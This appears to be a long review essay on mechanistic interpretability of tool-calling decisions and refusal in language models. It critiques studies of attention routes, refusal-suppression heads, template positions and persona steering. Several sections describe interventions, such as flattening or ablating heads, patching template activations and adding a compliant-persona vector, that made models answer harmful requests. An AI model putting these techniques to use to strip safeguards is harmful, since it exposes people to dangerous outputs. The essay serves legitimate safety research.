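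Amplifying the feature for known entities made the model decline only slightly less often. These results fit the explanation that detecting an unfamiliar name causes the model to decline at least as well as the explanation that it declines by default unless it recognizes the name. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unfamiliar-name feature reduced the attention that later heads pay to the name. This may be how the feature causes declining, since some of those heads normally retrieve facts about the entity.

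Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, got a different result in the same 2-billion-parameter chat model. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, but adding the average difference between them made the model invent more answers rather than fewer. Amplifying a sparse feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined to answer. That feature was in layer 22, while Ferrando and colleagues found their best features around layer 9, so Galeone and colleagues may have intervened after the model had used the information. Ferrando and colleagues also added vectors about twice as long as the activations, so their near-perfect control is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its natural strength. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studied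 a Polish model, found that steering could suppress declining as easily as induce it.

A model's familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether it can answer a question about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

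## Whether checking and promoting a tool call use different attention routes

In Qwen3-8B, MLP layers add most of the signal that decides between "write" and "discuss" requests, but they depend on attention heads to bring together information about the tool and the request. Liu and colleagues looked for the heads that do this when the available tool is irrelevant, and concluded that the models use two competing routes, or pathways. A semantic route checks whether the tool serves the user's goal and suppresses the call if it does not. A structural route matches the user's details to the tool's parameters and promotes the call. Their evidence that different attention weights matter for declining and for calling is fairly good. What the structural route computes is much less certain, because in Qwen3-8B it leads to the text that specifies the format of a call, and in the coding experiments that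 same text made the model call a tool almost every time.

### How contrastive attention attribution works

Patching is simplest when two prompts match token for token, as the "write" and "discuss" prompts nearly do. Replacing a Switch tool with a PlayStation tool, or one parameter with another, can change the number of tokens, so the positions no longer line up. Liu and colleagues' method, contrastive attention attribution, avoids this by scoring the original and altered prompts separately and comparing the group averages.

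The method starts with a measure of how strongly the model favours declining:

m = log P(most likely declining word) − log P(tool-call token)

Liu and colleagues use this difference partly because a confident model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where they barely respond to small changes, so gradients of the raw probability would understate a head's influence. They reverse the sign of the difference to study what favours a call.

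The effect of an attention weight α is the change in m when the team sets that weight to zero:

effect of α = m(prompt) − m(same prompt with α set to 0)

A positive effect means that the weight favoured declining, or favoured calling if the sign of m is reversed. A prompt of 300 tokens has about 45,000 pairs of positions for each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, so the team uses attribution patching to estimate the effect from the gradient:

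effect of α ≈ α × ∂m/∂α

For example, if a weight is 0.4 and its gradient is 2, the estimated effect is 0.8. One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimates for all the weights in a prompt. The approximation assumes that m changes linearly as the weight falls to zero, so it can be wrong when later layers respond non-linearly.

Prompts differ in length, so the method divides each one into spans, such as the tool definition, the format instruction and the user's query. A Qwen3 prompt has twelve spans. A link is one head carrying information from one span to another. To score a link, the method adds up the effects of all the head's attention weights between the two spans, then averages the total over the prompts in the group. Qwen3-8B has roughly 90,000 possible links.

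The method then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the highest score in the group, so that the strongest link scores 1. Finally, it subtracts the score on the altered prompts, the counterfactuals:

contrastive score = normalised score on originals − normalised score on counterfactuals

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one head's link scores 0.8 on the original prompts and 0.3 on the counterfactuals, which leaves a score of 0.5. Another head's link scores 0.9 on both, which leaves a score of 0, so it is excluded. The second link has more influence on the original prompts, but that influence doesn't depend on what the researchers changed.

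The subtraction is less reliable than this example suggests, because each group's scores are normalised by that group's highest score. A link could have an unnormalised effect of 0.9 in both groups. If the strongest link has an effect of 1 in the originals and 3 in the counterfactuals, the first link's normalised scores are 0.9 and 0.3. Subtracting them leaves 0.6, even though the link's unnormalised effect is the same in both groups.

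### What the two searches can find

Liu and colleagues ran the method twice, each time on 500 cases from SABEval, their dataset of irrelevant tools whose parameters fit the request. They used the version of the dataset with one added parameter.

| | Search for the semantic route | Search for the structural route |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cases** | Irrelevant tool, model declines | Irrelevant tool, model calls |
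| **Change to the tool** | Replace it with one that serves the request | Replace one parameter with one that does not fit |
| **Decision after the change** | Model calls | Model declines |
| **Links that score highly** | Favour declining more in the originals | Favour calling more in the originals |

Each search kept the highest-scoring links, up to a number equal to 2 per cent of the model's attention heads, which gave 23 links per route in Qwen3-8B. The later tests used tool templates not included in the searches, so the routes are not specific to particular tools.

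Both searches use the same measure with opposite signs, and that measure does not involve meaning or form. The names of the routes therefore depend on which cases the team chose and how it altered the tools. Because the method sets negative scores to zero, it can find only links that oppose a call when the tool is irrelevant and links that favour a call when the parameters fit. It would miss a link that favours a call because the tool is relevant, or one that opposes a call because a parameter has no value.

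The second omission could matter for ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, which made far fewer calls when the team added a parameter that the request did not fill. Some of that drop may come from links that respond to the missing value and oppose the call. These links would also match structure, but the search for the structural route isn't designed to find them. The method therefore partly creates the division between checking that suppresses calls and matching that promotes them.

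The team selected only cases where changing the tool reversed the model's decision, so a high-scoring link may be responding to relevance or parameter fit, or to a decision that other components have already largely made.

### The routes in Qwen3-8B

Each token in these models can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. The tool definition comes before the user's query, so the model can first compare the two at the query. Liu and colleagues found that in all five models, information about the tool flows mainly to the query positions and from there to the final span of the prompt, either directly or through the end of the user's turn.

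In Qwen3-8B, the two routes run through many of the same layers. Outside the earliest layers, the semantic route lies between about layers 12 and 25, and the structural route between about layers 7 and 23. The model therefore doesn't seem to finish one computation before starting the other.

The routes differ more in the positions they connect. The semantic route has more links at the user's query, where the model could compare "PlayStation" with "Nintendo Switch". The structural route has strong links between the format instruction and the final span, an empty reasoning block that switches off Qwen3's thinking mode. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the end of this block. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B have similar layouts. Liu and colleagues infer that excessive attention to formatting biases Qwen3 towards structural alignment.

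The concentration of semantic links at the query is plausible but not conclusive, because a structural route might also be dense there. Matching "Canadian" to a region parameter requires the model to compare the query with the tool too. The method treats the whole tool definition (name, description and parameters) as one span, so a link from that span to the query could carry the word "Nintendo" or the fact that the tool takes a region. Repeating the analysis on each part separately would show which parts each route uses.

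The team's diagrams also combine all the heads in a layer, so they show that the two routes connect different positions but not whether they share any heads. "Different routes" is therefore a safer description of the result than "different heads".

### Different layouts in ToolACE and Watt-Tool

ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B do not follow the Qwen3 pattern. In ToolACE-2.5-8B, the semantic route has more links at the tool definition and strongly attends to the instruction to point out when no function can be used. Qwen3's default prompt lacks this instruction. In Watt-Tool-8B, the structural route concentrates on the tool definition instead. Neither model's structural route concentrates on the format instruction.

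Both models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and their prompts are nearly identical, though ToolACE-2.5-8B's includes a short passage of dates. Their different layouts therefore probably come from their training on tool use. Even if every model has a semantic and a structural route, researchers can't assume that the routes will be in the same places in a new model.

Results from ToolACE-2.5-8B also weaken the claim that attention to the format causes the bias. The model made about as many errors in SABEval's basic cases as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, although it had no structural route focused on the format instruction. Attention to the format might contribute to the errors in Qwen3, but it can't be necessary for such errors in every model.

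Its semantic route may also include links that don't themselves compare the tool with the user's goal. The instruction about unusable functions comes before both the tool definition and the query. If a link carries that instruction to the tool definition, its attention weights can't depend on the user's request, which comes later. The link can still score highly if later layers combine what it carries with the request. Membership of the semantic route therefore means only that a link contributes to a decline when the tool is irrelevant.

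### Route strength in calls and declines

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the routes differ in strength between right and wrong decisions, using 500 cases in which the model wrongly called a tool and 500 in which it correctly declined to call one. They divided the 100 highest-scoring links for each route into ten groups by rank and set each group's attention weights to zero. They measured the effect directly this time instead of estimating it from gradients.

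In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the semantic links had less effect when the model wrongly called a tool than when it correctly declined, while zeroing the structural links had more effect. The team concludes that the relative strength of the two routes determines whether the model calls a tool.

This result follows partly from how the team chose the links. The search for the semantic route selected links that favoured declining more when the model declined than when it called, so we would expect those links to have more influence, on average, in declines. But in the search, the cases with a call had a relevant tool, whereas in the strength comparison the tool was irrelevant in both groups. The comparison therefore adds that the strength of the semantic route varies even when relevance does not.

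The same reasoning casts doubt on the name of the structural route. Every original SABEval case is structurally aligned, so if the route's strength depended only on whether the details fill the parameters, it should be about equally strong in calls and declines. The difference might arise because some matches are clearer to the model than others, such as a famous game title compared with an obscure one, or because the links become more influential when the model is about to call.

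Liu and colleagues also found that the structural route became stronger and the semantic route weaker as the number of matching parameters rose from the basic dataset to the version with four added parameters. In Qwen3-8B, the effect of zeroing the semantic route ranged from roughly 24 to 8 on the scale of m. In ToolACE-2.5-8B, it stayed between about 5 and 6, although that model's call rate also rose steeply. A weaker semantic route can therefore explain less of the rise in call rate for ToolACE-2.5-8B than for Qwen3-8B.

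The trend is consistent with each matching parameter adding to the case for a call. But calls also become much more common as matching parameters increase, and they have a stronger structural route and a weaker semantic one than declines do. The average over all cases would therefore move in the observed directions even if each route's strength stayed the same within calls and within declines. Reporting calls and declines separately for each number of parameters would distinguish these explanations.

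### Matching parameters or reading the format

The text that Liu and colleagues call the output instruction has the same wording as the format template in the coding experiments, and in both studies this text matters when the model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues compared how much the scaffold-reading heads attend to it on "write" and "discuss" requests. The head with the largest change attended to it an average of 73 percentage points more on "write" requests.

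Two results show that the model can use the format without matching parameters. The template alone was enough to produce calls when there were no parameters to fill, and attention to the template differed between "write" and "discuss" requests that fit the tool equally well. The heads also responded to the tool-call vector while the prompt stayed the same, so their contribution follows an internal signal in favour of calling, regardless of what produced it.

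This suggests an alternative explanation for the structural route. When Liu and colleagues replace a parameter, the details no longer fit and the model declines instead of calling the tool. A head that attends to the format whenever the model is heading towards a call would score high on the originals and lower on the counterfactuals. It would count as part of the structural route even if it never compared details with parameters.

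Contrastive attention attribution rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which a head reads the format equally strongly in every prompt and so makes calling the default. Such a head's scores would largely cancel in the subtraction, as with the invented head that scored 0.9 on both. The link from the format instruction survived the subtraction, so its influence probably changes when a parameter changes, unless normalising the two groups separately created the difference. It is still unclear whether the link responds to the fit or to the approaching decision.

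The scaffold-reading heads are in layers 29 and 33, after the tool-call vector has formed, but Liu and colleagues' structural route in Qwen3-8B ends at about layer 23. The two teams must have identified different heads. Adding a vector at layer 24 can't affect heads in earlier layers, so Gong and colleagues' evidence that format reading follows the decision doesn't apply to the structural route. Attention to the format in earlier layers might instead help create the signal in favour of a call.

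The difference in layers may come partly from how the studies measured effects. Liu and colleagues score a link by its total effect on the output, including how later layers respond. Gong and colleagues chose the scaffold-reading heads by their direct contribution to the call token, and the two heads in layer 33 had little total effect when the team replaced their outputs. That would give them low scores in contrastive attention attribution, but it doesn't explain why the layer 29 head, which had a larger effect, is absent. The tasks also differ, since one study varies the verb and the other varies the tool.

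### What the order of the prompt adds

The order of the prompt limits what the format link could be doing. The format instruction comes before the user's query, so its tokens can't hold anything about "Spider-Man" or Canada, and a head can't copy the result of a completed match from them. But in Qwen3 the instruction comes after the tool definition, so its tokens can hold information about the tool's parameters, while the final span can hold information about the user's details. A head connecting the two could therefore still do a kind of matching, by attending more strongly when the details fit the parameters.

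In ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, the format instruction comes before the tool definition, so it can't hold any information about the parameters. These are also the two models whose structural routes don't concentrate on the format instruction. We would expect this pattern if Qwen3 stored information about the tool at the format positions, and it is the best evidence in these results for the matching explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because the models also differ in family, training and prompt wording.

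Moving Qwen3's format instruction in front of the tool definition would be a direct test. If the structural route then shifted to the tool definition, the format positions had probably been supplying information about the parameters. If it stayed on the format instruction, the model was more likely using the route to read how to write a call. The unusual order might change the model's behaviour in other ways, so the test would also need to check that the model still calls relevant tools.

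Gong and colleagues' results from other model families are inconclusive. In Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Granite-3.3-8B, they measured attention to the tool definition instead of the format template. On requests for action, this attention rose by 41 percentage points in Mistral and 37 in Granite, in the head with the largest increase in each model. Figures for one head per model don't show how common the pattern is, but they are consistent with the evidence from ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B that reliance on the format text may be particular to Qwen.

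### Whether the routes stay separate

Even if checking and matching begin with different links, their results could merge before the model produces its first token. Gong and colleagues found some evidence of a common signal in the coding task. They swapped the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23, which made most "discuss" prompts produce calls. When they then restored only the activation's original position along the tool-call vector, the calls stopped completely. The call rate was 99.5 per cent when they restored everything except that position. Those layers therefore affect the decision through a single direction.

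If declining an irrelevant tool works the same way, the semantic and structural routes would push activations in opposite directions along this vector, and the later heads would read the combined result. Both teams could then be right about different stages. Neither team tested this. A simple test would be to zero each route's links up to layer 23 in Qwen3-8B and measure how far the activation at layer 24 moves along the vector.

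The routes are unlikely to be the whole mechanism. In a separate analysis, Gong and colleagues ranked the connections between components in Qwen3-8B and kept only the highest-ranked ones active. With 1,000 connections, the model recovered none of the difference between "write" and "discuss" prompts. It recovered 45 per cent with 20,000 and 81 per cent with 100,000. This is compatible with the finding that 23 links per route can matter, because Liu and colleagues alter those links while the rest of the network keeps working, and changing a few important links can reverse a decision that depends on thousands of others.

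Liu and colleagues' data already contain cases that could help separate parameter fit from the decision: those in which Qwen3-8B still called the irrelevant tool after the team replaced one parameter. The team excluded these cases from its search for the structural route because the decision had not changed, but they are useful here for the same reason. If the structural route is weaker in these cases than with the original parameters, it responds to parameter fit even when the model goes on to call the tool. If it is just as strong, it is more likely to be part of how the model produces a call. Applying the method to the "write" and "discuss" prompts would test the opposite situation, in which the decision changes and the fit does not.

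## Which attention heads and prompt positions carry refusal

Liu and colleagues sorted attention links in tool use by whether they favoured or opposed a call. If refusal works similarly, some heads should push a model towards declining a harmful request and others towards answering it. Researchers have found both kinds, but the evidence for heads that support refusal comes largely from ordinary chat models, while the clearest evidence for heads that suppress it comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply.

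### Heads that support refusal

In an early study, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled attention heads in the chat version of Llama 2 7B in two ways. The first makes a head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so it can't pick out the important ones. The second keeps the head's attention pattern but shrinks its output to almost nothing.

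Flattening a single head's attention raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 63 percentage points on one dataset and 58 on another. Only a small minority of the model's 1,024 heads had much effect. Shrinking the outputs of one to five heads instead changed the share by at most 3 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the request, and that this extraction depends on where the heads attend.

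The results could also mean that a flattened head interferes with refusal, rather than that refusal needs the head. Shrinking a head's output is close to ordinary ablation, so a negligible effect means that the model can refuse without that head. A flattened head still adds an average over the whole prompt to the residual stream. The most influential head is in one of the first layers, where a misleading signal can disrupt all later layers. The two methods also ranked different heads highest, so the comparison may not involve the same heads. When the team chose heads separately for each request, shrinking three of them did raise the share of answered requests, by 32 and 41 points, so different requests may rely on different heads.

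Many of the same heads ranked highly in Vicuna 7B, another model built on Llama 2. When the team replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, which has had no safety training, the chat model remained nearly as safe. The attention that refusal relies on therefore seems to exist before safety training, and the training probably changes how other components use the information. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that safety depends mainly on a limited subset of heads.

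### What the template positions hold

After the user's request, a chat template adds a few fixed tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal depends on these positions in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. For every head, they measured how much the last prompt position attends to the template and to the request, then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones of the same length.

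In all six models, some heads shifted their attention strongly from the request to the template when the request was harmful. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to the template's "assistant" token in a harmful one.

To test whether this matters for refusal, the team took the information that heads receive from one region at a time in a harmless prompt and patched it into the run on a harmful one, leaving the last position unchanged. A probe on the final activation measured how far the model moved towards complying. Patching the template positions in a few heads moved it a long way, while patching the request positions had little effect. In most models a wide gap remained even as the team patched more heads. Replacing the template information throughout the reply also made the models comply with many harmful requests.

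Leong and colleagues call this reliance on the template a shortcut, but it differs from the shortcut of matching details to parameters. The same template tokens follow every request, so form determines which positions the model reads. But because those tokens are identical in harmful and harmless prompts, any difference in their activations must come from the request. Earlier layers copy information from the request into the template positions before the last position reads them. Patching the request positions after that leaves the copy intact, which explains why it has so little effect.

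The experiment therefore shows where the model collects the information it uses to refuse, but not whether that information concerns harm or wording, because the harmful and harmless requests came from separate datasets. The team matched these for length but not for topic or vocabulary. Another result is modest evidence that the information concerns harm. The team trained probes at template positions in Llama 3 8B's middle layers, and these probes could also distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones over the first 50 tokens of the reply. A probe that had learned only the phrasing of requests should have failed on replies, although one that had learned alarming vocabulary might still have worked.

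Refusal differs from tool calling in the order of the prompt. Qwen3's format instruction comes before the user's request, but the template tokens that matter for refusal come after it and can summarise all of it. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested still refused most harmful requests without these tokens.

### The empty thinking span

When thinking mode is off, Qwen3's template has another position of this kind, the empty reasoning block where Liu and colleagues found strong links that favour tool calls. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to this block and appear to support refusal.

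The team was investigating why reasoning seems to make models less safe. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered with a harmful reply, as classified by GPT-4.1.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 14.1 |

Yan and colleagues then compared two probes in Qwen3-4B. The first separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and it worked throughout the prompt and the reasoning, with thinking on or off. The second separated the harmful requests that the model refused from those it fulfilled. With thinking off, it worked in later layers at the end of the user's turn and inside the empty thinking block. With thinking on, the two groups overlapped across the reasoning. However, the team averaged over all the reasoning tokens, which could hide a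 clear difference at a few of them.

For example, just before the first token of the reply, one head in layer 10 attends to the empty block when thinking is off and to the "assistant" token when thinking is on. Yan and colleagues interpret this shift as limiting rationalisation so that the model can refuse. But the two modes have different prompts, and there is no empty block to attend to when thinking is on. They also associate attention to "assistant" with producing a helpful answer, whereas in Leong and colleagues' example attention moved to that token when the request was harmful, so the name of a template token doesn't reliably indicate what a head obtains from it.

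The ablation is better evidence, because removing the heads that focus on the empty block weakened the refusal signal there more than removing random heads did. The team measured that signal with the probe, so the result is only indirect evidence of an effect on the replies. The empty block also matters for tool calls, so it is probably a general collection point just before the reply rather than one specific to refusal.

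### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for heads with the opposite effect in reasoning models. They first trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from the activation h at a single token:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe learns w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench and normal replies from ordinary conversations. The probe read the last layer at the final token and was over 95 per cent accurate on held-out examples. The team then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

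In models that often answered harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. The team calls this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

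To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues took each head's output at the cliff, set the outputs of all the other heads in its layer to zero, and applied the probe to what remained:

head's score = w · (head's contribution to the residual stream) + b

A high score means that the head pushes towards refusal, and a low score means that it pushes away. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly away, and the team named them refusal suppression heads. The score is an imperfect measure because the probe reads the last layer, and the layers between a head and the probe can change the effect of the head's output. Some heads will also score low for almost any direction. The ablation is therefore needed to show whether these heads affect behaviour.

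Before any intervention, two of the less safe models, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, gave harmful replies to 31 and 32 per cent of the direct requests in JailbreakBench, and to 38 and 19 per cent of the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak. Ablating the 3 per cent of heads that most suppressed refusal, about 30 heads in a model with 1,024, brought harmful replies below 10 per cent. Ablating 10 per cent of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the team didn't generate replies at that level because removing so many heads can make the output collapse.

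That risk also applies to the main result, because a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-4, counted the harmful replies, and a damaged model that writes nonsense would also produce fewer of them. The team did not report whether the ablated models began refusing harmless requests. If so, the heads would be promoting answers in general rather than overriding a judgement about harm. Yin and colleagues caution that ablation can affect other abilities and that the remaining components may compensate for those removed.

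The division between supporting and suppressing heads thus resembles the one in tool use only in its effects. The tool-use routes are at least named for what the researchers changed in the prompt, either relevance or parameter fit, whereas Yin and colleagues sorted heads solely by how they moved the refusal score. A suppressing head might respond to the form of the closing template, to the model's earlier plan to help, or to something else. The team argues that these heads must respond to earlier content, because the model's reasoning on harmless prompts ends with the same template and shows no cliff. But refusal scores on harmless prompts are presumably low throughout, which leaves no room for a drop.

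### How early the reasoning settles the outcome

Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. Their probe can't establish this, because its training examples, like those used to find the original refusal direction, don't separate harm from refusal. While the model reasons about a harmful request, the probe may mostly detect harm, and at the closing tokens, just before the reply, it may mostly detect whether the model will refuse. A model that is going to comply would then show a cliff even if it had never intended to refuse. The results from the two probes in Qwen3-4B fit this explanation, since harm was detectable throughout the reasoning but the outcome was not.

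Evidence from the reasoning text supports the same conclusion. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four models, including the same two from DeepSeek. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain, then scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Replies that followed the same chain of thought varied much less than replies to the same prompt overall. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation to 0.003. The chain of thought therefore influences whether the model refuses.

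To find out when the outcome is settled, the team sampled 32 prompts for each of two models, all prompts on which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut a chain off at progressively later points and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the variation declined gradually.

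Small changes to the opening sentence could reverse the result. An opening that presented a request about identity theft as coming from somebody else led to an average compliance score of 0.00 over 15 replies, while one that presented it as a problem the model was working on led to 0.98. The openings differ in meaning, but the user's request is equally harmful in both cases. The same openings had similar effects in DeepSeek's other model, which suggests that both models learned the association from R1's reasoning.

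If the first sentence can settle the outcome, the cliff at the end of the reasoning is unlikely to always be the deciding point. The heads at the closing tokens may instead carry forward a choice that the text already reflects. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts where the reasoning made the difference, so their result may not hold for requests that a model nearly always answers or nearly always refuses. Comparing the refusal score between their chains that end in refusal and those that end in compliance would show whether the plateau predicts the outcome or only registers harm.

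### Persona and late suppression

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) makes a stronger claim about late suppression, arguing that a model can compute a refusal normally and then fail to express it because of its persona, the character it adopts in conversation. Zhong and Li intervened on directions in the residual stream of ordinary chat models rather than on heads. They obtained a "compliant persona" direction by subtracting average activations under instructions to be evasive from those under instructions to be forthcoming.

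They added this vector at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests and then tried to undo its effect. The table gives the percentage of replies that a keyword search classified as refusals.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona vector added | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Added, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Added, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
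| Added, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Added, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

The experiment's design nearly guarantees the recovery at layer 20, which Zhong and Li treat as their strongest evidence. They remove the direction immediately after adding the vector, in the same layer, so the removal mostly undoes the addition. Removal at layer 18 comes before the addition, so it could hardly have worked. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the direction there, two layers after the addition, still restored most refusals in Llama, so much of the added vector's effect must occur after that point. By layer 24, the vector had already had part of its effect on later computation.

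The results of adding the refusal direction also suggest that refusal depends on the late layers, though less clearly. Adding it at layer 22 brought Llama's refusal rate back up to 42.8 per cent, while adding it at layer 14 left the rate at 2.6 per cent. But adding it that early may simply have damaged the output. One classifier labelled 98 per cent of the resulting replies unsafe, yet another measure found almost no harmful information in them. Even with the persona vector alone, 56 per cent of Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and such replies were typically incoherent or off topic.

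"Persona" may also be too broad a name for the direction. Several of the evasive instructions explicitly told the model to refuse, so the contrast partly measures willingness to answer. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so one is not just the reverse of the other. However, Wollschläger and colleagues' results show that low cosine similarity doesn't make directions independent. Every test that removed the persona direction also added the persona vector at layer 20. Removing the direction from an otherwise unaltered model, on harmful requests that the model normally answers, would show whether persona affects refusal without steering.

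## Whether the model misses irrelevance or notices it and calls anyway

Yin and colleagues interpret the refusal cliff as a model recognising harm and then suppressing its refusal. Wrong tool calls could have a similar cause. A model that calls the Switch tool about a PlayStation game may not have computed that the tool can't help, or it may have computed this and called anyway because other signals, such as matching parameters, outweighed it. Preventing such calls would require a better check in the first case, and giving the existing check more influence in the second.

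Most of the internal evidence concerns two related errors: calling a tool when the user has left out a required detail, and calling a tool for a question the model could have answered without one. The tool is relevant in both cases, so this evidence applies to irrelevant tools only by analogy.

### The call offset in six models

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call, Ross and colleagues' benchmark of close mismatches. The models nearly always called a tool when a call was warranted, but seldom asked for a missing detail.

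One explanation is that the models have more internal evidence for calling than against it. Shi and colleagues propose instead that the models favour a call even when the evidence is balanced. To test this, they first needed to measure the evidence on each side.

They trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and read its features at the last prompt token, in a middle-to-late layer. A language model then sorted the replies, correct or not, into tool calls and requests for missing information. The team scored each feature by the difference between its average activations in the two groups, and by how reliably it was more active in one group. They labeled features that ranked near the top on both scores "call" features if they were more active before calls, and "no-call" features if they were more active before requests for information. As few as five of these features could predict the decision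 almost as well as the full activations.

The margin m summarises the evidence as a single number:

m = average activation of call features − average activation of no-call features

The team then fitted a curve that converts the margin into the probability of a call:

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

β measures how strongly the decision depends on the margin, and β₀ is a constant offset. If the margin explained the decision completely, β₀ would be zero, and balanced evidence (m = 0) would give a 50 per cent chance of a call. A positive β₀ means something other than the margin makes a call more likely.

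Suppose, with invented values, that β = 2 and β₀ = 1. When the evidence is balanced (m = 0), the probability of a call is σ(1), or about 73 per cent. Calling and not calling are equally likely only when 2m + 1 = 0, which is at m = −0.5, where the evidence against calling is stronger than the evidence for it.

All six models had a negative neutral point in the main analysis, which used 25 features per side (19 call features in Gemma 3 1B). The last column shows how the estimate changes with fewer features.

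| Model | Calls when a call is warranted (%) | Asks when a detail is missing (%) | Chance of a call at m = 0 (%) | Same, with 5 features per side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 | 37.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 | 37.6 | 99.6 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6 | 2.3 | 99.1 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2 | 5.6 | 86.0 | 24.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7 | 34.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.8 |

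In Qwen3.5-4B, requests with a missing detail had an average margin of −0.165, so the evidence against calling was slightly stronger. But the neutral point was −0.533, and the fitted curve gives an 81 per cent chance of a call at a margin of −0.165. On this reading, the model detects the missing detail, but too weakly to stop the call.

The wrong calls support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues report that wrong calls had lower margins than correct ones, so the activations partly distinguished the two even though the model called a tool in both cases. They report this pattern in all six models, though the separation was slight in the two Gemma models.

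### Other explanations for the offset

The fitted offset includes every influence on the decision that the margin leaves out. These could include a built-in preference for calling, call features that the team didn't select, or the tendency to call that Gong and colleagues trace to the scaffold.

It also partly reflects how often the model called. If the margin contained no information, the fit would set β close to zero and choose β₀ to match the overall call rate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the team fitted the curve to 1,889 calls and 419 requests for information, so an uninformative margin would still give an 82 per cent chance of a call at m = 0.

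Weighting the two groups equally would lower β₀ by about ln(1,889/419), or 1.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, this would reduce the chance of a call at m = 0 from 89 to 65 per cent and move the neutral point from −0.53 to −0.16. The offset would be much smaller but still favour calling.

The same adjustment matters more on ACEBench, a second benchmark, where the team reused the original features on 100 requests, half of which warranted a call. All four models for which the team could estimate the offset favoured calling at m = 0. Equal weighting would leave Qwen3.5-4B at about 55 per cent and Ministral 3 8B at 52, close to no preference. This may overcorrect, because some of the surplus calls are the over-calling that the offset is meant to explain.

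A further problem is that the margin gives the two averages equal weight, and the model may not. Imagine a model with no offset, in which call features count twice as much as no-call features:

P(call) = σ(2 × call average − no-call average)

When both averages are 1, the chance of a call is again σ(1), or 73 per cent, but here only because the model weights the features differently. Fitting a separate weight for each average, alongside the constant, would distinguish unequal weights from a true offset. The team also tried steering against the offset, but that could reduce calls under either explanation.

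The estimates also depend on the team's choices. Using five features instead of 25 reversed the preference in Gemma 3 4B and nearly removed it in Ministral 3 8B. Dividing each feature by its typical variation before averaging lowered Qwen3.5-4B's chance of a call at m = 0 from 89 to 78 per cent. The direction of the preference was more stable, and 34 of 36 versions still showed a preference for calling when the team retrained the autoencoders with other layers, settings and random seeds. But every version used the same equally weighted comparison, so this agreement doesn't rule out the alternative.

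The preference for calling is therefore fairly well established, but its size and its claimed independence from the activations are not.

### Missing details and irrelevant tools

The "no-call" group also limits what the offset can show about irrelevance, because it contains only requests for missing information. Shi and colleagues excluded replies saying that the available tools couldn't answer the question, which are the replies a model should give when a tool is irrelevant. A feature that responds to a missing city or date may not respond to an irrelevant tool.

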